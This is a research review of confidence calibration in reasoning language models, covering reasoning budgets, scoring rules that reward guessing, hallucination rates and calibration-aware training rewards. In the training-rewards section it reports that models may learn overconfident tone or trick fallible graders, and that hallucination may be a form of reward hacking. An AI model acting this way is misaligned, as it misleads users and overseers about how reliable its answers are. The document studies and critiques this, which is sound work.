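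$$\Delta\text{gap} = \big[\text{conf}(B_2)-\text{conf}(B_1)\big] - \big[\text{acc}(B_2)-\text{acc}(B_1)\big]$$

More reasoning widens the gap between confidence and accuracy only if confidence gains more points. If confidence rises from 80% to 90% while accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20. If accuracy stays at 50%, the same rise in confidence widens the gap to 40 points.

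Extra confidence can also widen the gap between confidence and accuracy only so far, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Many models already state 90% or more on nearly every question, and a model that averages 95% can gain at most five points. If its accuracy improves by more than that, the gap narrows whatever happens to its confidence. Reasoning should therefore widen the gap most in models that start out fairly cautious, on questions where accuracy has stopped improving.

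### Three comparisons that studies mix

The direct way to test whether more reasoning raises confidence faster than accuracy is to give the same model the same questions with a smaller and a larger reasoning budget. Many studies instead compare a reasoning model with an ordinary chat model, which changes the training as well as the amount of reasoning. Others sort one model's answers by the length of the reasoning trace, which mixes the effect of length with that of question difficulty.

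These comparisons can disagree and still all be correct. For example, a reasoning model could be better calibrated than its chat counterpart at every reasoning budget, yet become less well calibrated as its own budget grows. A few researchers also ask for a model's confidence before and after it solves a question, or interrupt the trace partway. Both methods hold the model and the question fixed, so they come close to isolating the effect of the budget.

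### Larger budgets for the same model

Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, both from early 2025, at low, medium and high reasoning levels and averaged the two models' results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence rose by about five points, half as much as their accuracy. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, neither measure changed much.

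The result was the opposite on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Every model in the study got fewer than 40% of them right. More reasoning raised accuracy slightly and the ECE by much more. SimpleQA includes only questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once, which could inflate the gap between confidence and accuracy in the same way as the selection of questions for Humanity's Last Exam. But the questions were the same at every reasoning budget, so selection is a poor explanation for the increase in ECE.

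Mei and colleagues also looked separately at the questions the models got wrong at all three levels. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. This average rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. They conclude that deeper reasoning reinforces mistaken lines of thought, and compare this to an experiment in which people with more time to think grew more confident even when their answers stayed the same.

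A perfectly calibrated model could produce this pattern too. Suppose a model finds 100 questions equally hard. At a low reasoning budget, it answers 50 correctly and states 50% confidence in each answer. At a high budget, it answers the same 50 and another 30 correctly, and states 80% confidence. It is calibrated both times, but its confidence has risen by 30 points on the 20 questions it never solves. The SimpleQA result is stronger evidence that reasoning raises confidence faster than accuracy, because accuracy hardly changed.

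Other work on factual recall suggests the same, although it measures how readily a model answers, not its stated confidence. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models without web access on three sets of factual questions. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". On SimpleQA, more reasoning effort raised the share of wrong answers by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Accuracy didn't improve consistently for any of the three models.

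Almost all of gpt-oss-20b's new errors (95.0%) were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. If the model answers whenever its internal confidence passes some threshold, the extra reasoning moved many more questions past that threshold, and the model got most of them wrong. The experiment can't show whether confidence rose or the threshold fell. Some other models gave fewer wrong answers at higher effort. xAI's Grok-3 mini gave 4.4 points fewer on SimpleQA, mostly because it declined more often.

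Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with an argument from information theory. Nobody can work out a stranger's date of birth from the wording of a question. Whatever a model knows about such a fact is in its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, and the model produces its trace from the question, the weights and random draws. Let $A$ be the fact, $W$ the weights, $T$ the trace and $q$ the question. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

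$$I(A;T\mid q) \le I(A;W\mid q)$$

A reasoning trace can't contain more information about a fact than the model's weights do, however long it gets. Mathematical problems are different because the question determines the answer and the model only has to derive it.

The inequality sets an upper limit, and a model may need some reasoning to reach it. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES, a test whose questions combine several facts, when reasoning effort went from low to medium. Going from medium to high added nothing. The argument also doesn't explain the rise in wrong answers, since a model that gains no information from further reasoning could keep the same confidence.

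A much-studied climate task gives larger numbers, but its models don't rate their confidence in their own answers. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, used statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The reports' scientists label many statements with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence. Lacombe and his co-authors hid these labels, asked models to predict them, and scored the labels from 0 to 3. They called a model overconfident if its average prediction was above the experts' average.

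By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 6% overconfident without reasoning and 21.3% overconfident with a budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about the strength of evidence that various substances cause cancer, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. With more reasoning, the model overstated scientists' certainty more. If it had also given its own guesses a 40% chance of being right, which was close to its real accuracy, it would still have been well calibrated about its own answers.

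Its accuracy on the climate statements was 41.7% without reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The test had 300 statements, so the model got ten more right at its peak than without reasoning, and 18 fewer at its low. Lacombe and colleagues think the model reasoned too much. It may instead have had too few tokens to finish reasoning. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 models often can't finish their reasoning at small budgets, and that their accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than six points between 256 and 1,024 tokens. Unfinished reasoning would also explain why accuracy recovered at the largest budgets.

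More reasoning effort made no clear difference to overconfidence in newer models. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. With each estimate, the models had to give a range with a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort level.

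The models gave wider ranges at higher effort, which is the right correction for overconfidence, but the share of true values inside those ranges did not change significantly between low, medium and high effort. The comparison is harder to interpret because the models did not answer the same set of questions at each effort level. Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions at low effort, mostly because it refused or asked for clarification, but answered all of them at high effort. Its high-effort results therefore include questions it had skipped before, which were probably harder.

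### Confidence before and after solving

*CALIBER* (2026), a paper about calibrating models before and after they reason, points out that the earlier confidence is about whether the model can solve the question, while the later confidence is about one particular answer. If a model solves a question in six runs out of ten, its ideal confidence beforehand is 60% in every run. Its ideal confidence afterwards is 100% in the six successful runs and 0% in the other four. Both average 60%, so we can compare the overconfidence gaps before and after reasoning, but even an ideal model's confidence would change on individual runs.

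*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) measured confidence and accuracy in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 400 logic puzzles, 500 mathematical problems and 750 trivia questions. Each model rated its confidence before working on each question and again after answering it. Both ratings are compared with the same answers, so accuracy is fixed and any change in calibration error comes from confidence alone.

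| Model and questions | ECE before solving | ECE after solving |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 |

Claude's result on logic puzzles is the only clear case of harm. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.767 to 0.695, so its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But GPT-5.4 improved by even more on the same puzzles, so the explanation can't just be that logic puzzles inflate confidence. Kale also had annotators sort 200 wrong answers by type of error. Average confidence mostly fell after solving, even on answers with invented facts, where it went from 83.7% to 75.8%. That is an improvement, but still far too high for answers that are all wrong.

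The experiment can't establish the effects of long reasoning, because Kale capped every output at 450 tokens and reasoning models often write thousands on a hard puzzle. The cap may have cut off some solutions before they reached an answer. A model that overrates an unfinished solution has a different problem from one that has reasoned for too long.

### Reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts

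The best evidence that reasoning helps calibration comes from comparisons with chat models. Yoon and colleagues used six sets of questions to compare six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a lower ECE, a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC.

Higher accuracy can't explain all of this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart GLM-4, but its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246). If both models were overconfident throughout, average confidence was about 78% for GLM-Z1 and 89% for GLM-4. Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on and off, was also much better calibrated with reasoning on, so differences in training are less likely to explain the whole result.

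On hard mathematics, reasoning models can be more confident than chat models and still have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The chat model Qwen2.5-32B got 9.7% of them right and had an ECE of 0.752. A version trained on the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, got 65.7% right and had an ECE of 0.240. If we again assume overconfidence throughout, average confidence rose from about 85% to 90%, while accuracy rose by 56 points, so the gap shrank by 51 points.

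Small reasoning models did worse than chat models on factual questions. Zeng and colleagues compared a chat model and a reasoning model, each with 14 billion parameters. On questions that both attempted, the reasoning model's accuracy was 10.5%, two percentage points lower than the chat model's, and its ECE was 0.692, compared with 0.598 for the chat model. The reasoning model also attempted many questions on which the chat model had said it didn't know, and got 2.4% of them right with an average confidence of about 74%. DeepSeek-R1 had less of this problem. On the questions that it and its chat counterpart both attempted, it was more accurate and its ECE was 0.317, compared with 0.496 for the chat model.

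Yoon and colleagues also measured how calibration changed over the course of a trace. They cut each trace at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its length, and had the model give an answer and a confidence at each point. They used factual questions, on which accuracy stays fairly stable when a trace ends early. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily on nearly every measure. The chat models showed no consistent improvement, and some got worse.

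This seems to contradict the SimpleQA result, since both experiments used factual questions on which reasoning added little accuracy. But SimpleQA is harder, and the two experiments added reasoning at different points in the trace. Yoon and colleagues measured calibration from no reasoning up to the model's normal stopping point. When they forced models to continue past that point by adding the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve further. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues note that switching reasoning on can help with factual questions even where raising the effort further doesn't. The first part of a trace may therefore improve calibration, and later parts may add little or make it worse.

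### Longer traces on harder questions

Some studies report lower confidence in longer traces. Zeng and colleagues found this on two sets of science questions, but accuracy was also lower in the longer traces, so the result is less direct evidence against the claim than it appears. The expected calibration error (ECE) showed no clear trend up to 10,000 tokens and rose modestly beyond that in the smaller models.

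Differences in question difficulty could make longer traces end with lower confidence, even if extra reasoning always raised confidence. For example, a model might write 2,000 tokens on an easy question and end with 95% confidence, then write 10,000 on a hard one and end with 70%. But if we had stopped it after 2,000 tokens on the hard question, it might have given 50%, in which case the other 8,000 tokens raised its confidence by 20 points.

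The drop in confidence on long traces still shows that the model responds to difficulty, at least in part. But it doesn't show what would happen on the same question with a different reasoning budget.

In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks with many solutions, such as listing every possible timetable without conflicts, and compared each model's confidence in its list with the share of all solutions it had found. Longer reasoning traces were associated with lower confidence across tasks. The researchers then stopped the traces after different numbers of reflection rounds, in which a model goes back over its work. With more rounds, the models found more of the solutions and became less confident. Task difficulty can't explain this, because the researchers compared different stopping points in the same traces.

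The kind of task probably helped, because each new timetable a model finds is evidence that its earlier list was incomplete and that there may be more to find. Recalling a single date provides no such evidence. Even with this advantage, the small model Qwen3-8B found only about 10% of the timetables using long reasoning and had an ECE of 77 points, which implies an average confidence of about 87%.

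### The lock-in explanation

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer an explanation for why confidence might rise without accuracy. They call it hypothesis lock-in, and it has three steps:

1. Early in the trace, the model writes down a guess, which may be right or wrong.
2. The guess becomes part of the text from which the model generates every later token. Sentences that agree with the guess are now more likely than sentences that contradict it, and each one makes further agreement more likely.
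3. When the model states its confidence, the text in front of it mostly supports one answer, so it gives a high number.

A longer reasoning trace contains more text supporting the model's guess, but the model generated that text from the guess, so it isn't independent evidence that the guess is right.

In the mathematical version, the first guess is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Let $C_B$ be the share of the trace that supports the guess at budget $B$, and let stated confidence be an increasing function $g$ of that share. If the model never abandons its guess, accuracy is $1-\varepsilon$ at every budget, and

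$$\text{gap}(B) = E[g(C_B)] - (1-\varepsilon)$$

If the first guess is right 60% of the time and confidence rises from 70% to 95%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 points to 35. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the model can't change its first answer. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models sometimes change their answers. They expected calibration error to fall at first, as reasoning corrects simple mistakes, and to rise later.

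The test used 47 trick questions, such as whether all C are A if all A are B and all B are C. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model from 2024, and the reasoning budgets were set by four prompts. The lightest was an instruction to answer directly, and the heaviest was an instruction to try several approaches and check the work. The last column of the table is the sum of the reported gap and the accuracy.

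| Budget | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 95.4% |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 98.1% |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 98.9% |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 98.4% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy was smallest at the largest reasoning budget, contrary to the lock-in model. From no reasoning to heavy reasoning, confidence rose by three points and accuracy by 28. Only the step from light to medium reasoning resembles the predicted drift, and the gap grew there mainly because accuracy fell by eight points, while confidence rose by less than one. The tested model is also a poor test of the prediction because it started at 95% confidence, which left almost no room for a rise.

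The study has other problems too. The ECEs it reports run from 0.015 to 0.104, far below the gaps. Both can't describe the same answers, because the ECE can't be smaller than the absolute value of the gap. Only 574 of the 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence. Models may leave out their confidence more often when they are unsure, which would make the remaining answers look more confident than the full set.

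Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a rule that stops a model's reasoning when its confidence exceeds an estimate of its accuracy by more than 10 points. They haven't tested it. In their data the gap was above 10 points at every budget, so with an accurate estimate the rule would have stopped the model at the first check, whether or not more reasoning would have helped.

Traces from a real reasoning model give lock-in more support. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b was asked when a researcher received an honor from AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, it declined to answer, but at high effort its trace went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. The trace also mentioned a CV and a list of fellows on a website, but the model could not look up either one. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency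 to look for support for what they already believe.

On SimpleQA, the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the answer actually appeared roughly three times as many tokens into the trace. The text after that point grew by a factor of about 12, and the wrong answer kept recurring in it. This is consistent with lock-in, but right answers may recur in the same way, and the analysis covered only wrong ones.

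Yoon and colleagues tested more directly whether supporting text raises confidence. They had GPT-4.1 edit the traces of a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to keep only the steps that supported the final answer. The reasoning model then gave its answer and confidence again, based on the edited trace. Accuracy hardly changed, but the ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, and from 0.195 to 0.341 on NonambigQA. It was about as high with no trace at all, at 0.150 and 0.359.

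The third step of the lock-in explanation seems right, at least for this model, which became overconfident when given one-sided text. The second step is the weak one, because the original traces weren't one-sided. They included alternatives and reversals, which kept confidence down, as in the example where the model considered Pericles before settling on Cleisthenes. The original traces were also longer than the edited ones and led to better calibration, so length alone can't be the cause of overconfidence.

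Chat models can benefit from this kind of reasoning too. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of it in the prompt, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. Guan and colleagues also attribute overconfidence to settling too early on a few lines of thought, but in their account longer reasoning corrects this. The two accounts are compatible if the content of the extra reasoning matters more than its length. Unjustified confidence should fall when the model considers real alternatives and rise when it repeats its first guess.

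### When the gap widens

The table below shows the changes in accuracy and confidence separately for the main results, in percentage points. Except in the Llama figures, each ECE is taken as the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, which is exact only if the model was overconfident at every level of confidence.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat to reasoning model, 32B, AIME (Zeng and colleagues) | +56.0 | +4.8 | −51.2 |
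| No reasoning to heavy, Llama-3.1-8B (Hiremath and Hiremath) | +27.8 | +3.0 | −24.8 |
| Low to high budget, GPQA (Mei and colleagues) | +10.8 | +5.3 | −5.5 |
| GLM-4 to GLM-Z1, NonambigQA (Yoon and colleagues) | −7.0 | −10.7 | −3.7 |
| Chat to reasoning model, 14B, factual questions (Zeng and colleagues) | −2.0 | +7.4 | +9.4 |
| Before to after solving, Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic (Kale) | 0 | +13.1 | +13.1 |

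Confidence rose by 3 to 13 points in five of the six rows. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank where accuracy rose more than confidence, and grew where accuracy fell or stayed the same. So the best single predictor of how the gap changes is whether the model can still gain accuracy on the questions at hand. The GLM comparison is the exception, because the reasoning model's accuracy fell but its confidence fell even more.

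The difference between recall and deduction matters mainly because it affects how much accuracy can still rise. More reasoning can correct a wrong proof, but it can't supply a date the model never learned. The distinction isn't strict, because reasoning improved calibration on the factual questions that Yoon and colleagues used, and it may not raise accuracy on deductions far beyond a model's ability. None of these experiments varied the reasoning budget on such deductions, so we don't know how confidence changes when a strong model reasons for hours about a theorem it can't prove.

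Access to evidence can help a model answer questions it can't answer from memory, if the evidence contains the answer. In the climate task, web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, a far larger gain than Gemini 2.5 Flash got from any reasoning budget. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information is the bottleneck. But the IPCC's reports are online, with the confidence labels printed next to the statements, so the search may have found the labels themselves.

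Hobor and colleagues calculated their statistics from raw data so that models couldn't look them up in published sources. In a small trial with four models, web search made the estimates worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's fell by about half, but on only 32 questions, and the improvement was not statistically significant. A model that finds a related statistic instead of the right one may rely on it too much. The trial doesn't show whether search changed the overconfidence gap, because these results measure the error of the estimates, not how often the models' 95% ranges contained the true value.

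## How training rewards shape stated confidence

In most of the experiments on reasoning budgets, the models' confidence was already high before they did any extra reasoning. One likely reason is that developers usually train and test models by rewarding right answers and giving nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains.

### Why guessing pays

If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model with a chance $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Answering therefore gives a higher average score whenever $p$ is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing an unknown birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining.

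A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If the test's designer wants models to answer only when their chance of being right exceeds a threshold $t$, a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With a 50% chance it can expect to lose a point, so it should abstain.

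Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If we add $t/(1-t)$ to every score and multiply the result by $1-t$, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0, and the best choice on each question stays the same. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models with a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut the number of wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

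Neither scheme helps much if the model can't estimate its chance of being right. If a model gets 40% of questions right but can't tell which ones, it should abstain on all of them at a threshold of 0.75.

### The case against accuracy-only benchmarks

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models still make up facts, or hallucinate, because they are rewarded for guessing. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

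Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They prove that a model can pick up errors at this stage even if every training document is true. The proof compares writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, and let $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ be the share of mistakes the model makes when it judges an even mixture of the two. Then the share of errors in the text it writes satisfies

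$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures a form of miscalibration that is small after pretraining. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, and a model that can't recognize the right date will usually write a wrong one. In a special case of the result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

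Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most benchmarks discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues imagine Model A, which abstains whenever it is unsure, and Model B, which is otherwise the same but always guesses. Model B scores higher on any test that counts only right answers. The researchers therefore think that a few extra hallucination tests won't be enough, and that organizers need to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes one point for a right answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

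*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. A model's calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't affect its rank.

It is less clear how much hallucination the incentive causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both lack of knowledge and the reward for not abstaining, but don't separate the two experimentally. A benchmark score also isn't necessarily a training reward. OpenAI says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. A laboratory that picks its releases by benchmark score puts only indirect pressure on a model, but the pressure is direct if developers also train on the benchmark's problems. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes this for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic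 word problems, where any response without the correct number earns zero.

More importantly for stated confidence, the argument explains why a model answers but not why it says it is 95% confident. A model could guess "September 10", add that it is 0.3% confident, and still have a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. The scoring rule neither penalizes nor rewards reporting that low confidence.

### Similar accuracy, three times the errors

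OpenAI illustrates how guessing adds errors by comparing two of its small reasoning models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would still rank o4-mini higher, by two percentage points.

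The older model answered 51 percentage points more of the questions, but its accuracy was only two points higher. If the two models knew roughly the same facts, only about 4% of those extra answers were right. The two models score equally when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4%. Any larger penalty favors the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini.

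But gpt-5-thinking-mini still guesses too much for many purposes. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 48 and got 22 of those right, or 46%. If each wrong answer lost one point, it would score 22 − 26 = −4 per 100 questions, which is worse than the zero it would get by abstaining on everything.

### What a hallucination rate measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, run by the company Artificial Analysis, that does penalize guessing. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics and come from academic and industry sources. The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores abstentions, and a score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A wrong answer therefore loses one point, as much as a right answer gains, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above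 a threshold of 50%.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, so a very accurate model can still have a high rate. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, answers nine wrongly and abstains on one, its hallucination rate is 90%, although only 9% of its responses are wrong.

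The SimpleQA results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) show how much the definition of "hallucination rate" matters. In it, OpenAI defines the rate as the share of all questions a model gets wrong. The last three columns of the table are calculated from OpenAI's figures for right and wrong answers, and the final column uses the Artificial Analysis definition.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong | Wrong, as share of not right |
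|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 15 | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 8 | 100% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | −1 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | −8 | 93% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | −20 | 35% |

The large reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, has the best net score but a hallucination rate of 89%. The smallest model has a hallucination rate of 35% but answers very few questions correctly. Abstention also changed much more between generations for the small models than for the large ones, so gpt-5-thinking-mini isn't typical of the GPT-5 family.

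Current figures show the same tension. On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrong. That is roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't get right, and this share is its hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. Next is LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a very small model, at 8%. OpenAI offers a reason why a small model might do well here. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough.

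The best model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can be at most about 66%. With a three-point penalty, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and Argon would score higher with any accuracy above about 49%.

A well-calibrated model can have a high hallucination rate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, correctly assigns that probability to its answers, and answers every question. Its hallucination rate is 100%, but with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, answering was the best choice every time because each answer had an expected score of 0.2 points. The rate measures only how often the model answers rather than abstains on questions it doesn't get right. Checking its calibration would require its stated confidence, which this test doesn't report.

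Comparisons over time also need care, because the October 2026 version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. GPT-5.5's rate was 86%, measured over the responses that weren't correct, so about 37% of all its responses were wrong. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the high scores, because the public and private questions gave almost identical results across 86 models.

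### Why a correctness reward leaves confidence free

Reasoning models learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each question several times, and a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the text of correct attempts more likely and that of incorrect attempts less likely.

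If the model states its confidence after its answer, the answer has already determined the reward. A wrong answer earns zero whether the model states 99% or 5% confidence. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that such a reward does nothing to lower the stated confidence of wrong answers.

Training with a correctness reward can make a model's calibration better or worse. *CALIBER*, a paper from Cohere Labs, reports training a 30-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 83.3%, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.137 to 0.162. AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.528, so the model's confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Fan and colleagues found that calibration improved in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy rose from 44.0% to 71.7%, its ECE fell from 0.474 to 0.174, and its AUROC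 rose from 0.640 to 0.820. Much of the fall in ECE came from accuracy rising toward a confidence that was already high.

Rewards from fallible graders can do more harm than a plain correctness check. If a confident tone makes an answer more convincing to the human or model grading it, training rewards the tone itself. The GPT-5 system card says that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their own reasoning indicates uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

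### A reward for the true probability

A small change to the reward makes honesty the best policy. Let $c$ be the stated confidence, and pay the model $2c - c^2$ when its answer is right and $-c^2$ when it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\,(2c - c^2) + (1-p)(-c^2) = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last form shows that the expected reward is greatest when $c = p$ and falls with the square of the distance between them. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, about 0.24 if it states 95%, and 0.27 if it states 30%.

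An honest model's expected reward is $p^2$, so it still gains by finding better answers. If the reward measured only calibration, the model could get a perfect score by deliberately writing a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

The best-known version of this idea is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, it starts with the correctness reward $z$, which is 1 or 0, and subtracts the Brier score of the answer:

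$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

For a right answer this is $1 - (c-1)^2 = 2c - c^2$, and for a wrong one it is $-c^2$, so the two rewards are identical.

The choice of a fixed penalty also matters less if the model reports honest probabilities. Training with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers produces a model that abstains when its confidence is below 75%, whatever the user needs. If the model instead states its true probability of being correct, a doctor can ignore answers below 95% and someone looking for ideas can read every answer above 20%.

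### Results on factual questions

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions with this reward. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166.

They then compared the reward with simpler corrections on five sets of factual questions. Before training, 88.5% of the model's wrong answers had a confidence above 50%. Rescaling all confidences by one common rule reduced this to 69.4%. Teaching the model to copy suitable confidence labels reduced it to 7.3% or 8.6%, depending on the labels, but the model then got fewer questions right. The calibrated reward reduced it to 3.2%, and the share of exactly matching answers rose from 24.5% to 27.4%.

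In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a special marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and lost 2 points without it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, it pays when

$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p)$$

which means at any chance below about 57%. The marker is therefore a yes-or-no version of the threshold rule, with the advantage that it comes while there is still time to look something up.

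After this training, the share of wrong answers that contained the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% across six sets of questions, so about 41% of wrong answers still came without a warning. Average accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain may come from formatting, because the untrained model finished with a proper answer line only 58.9% of the time and the trained one almost always did.

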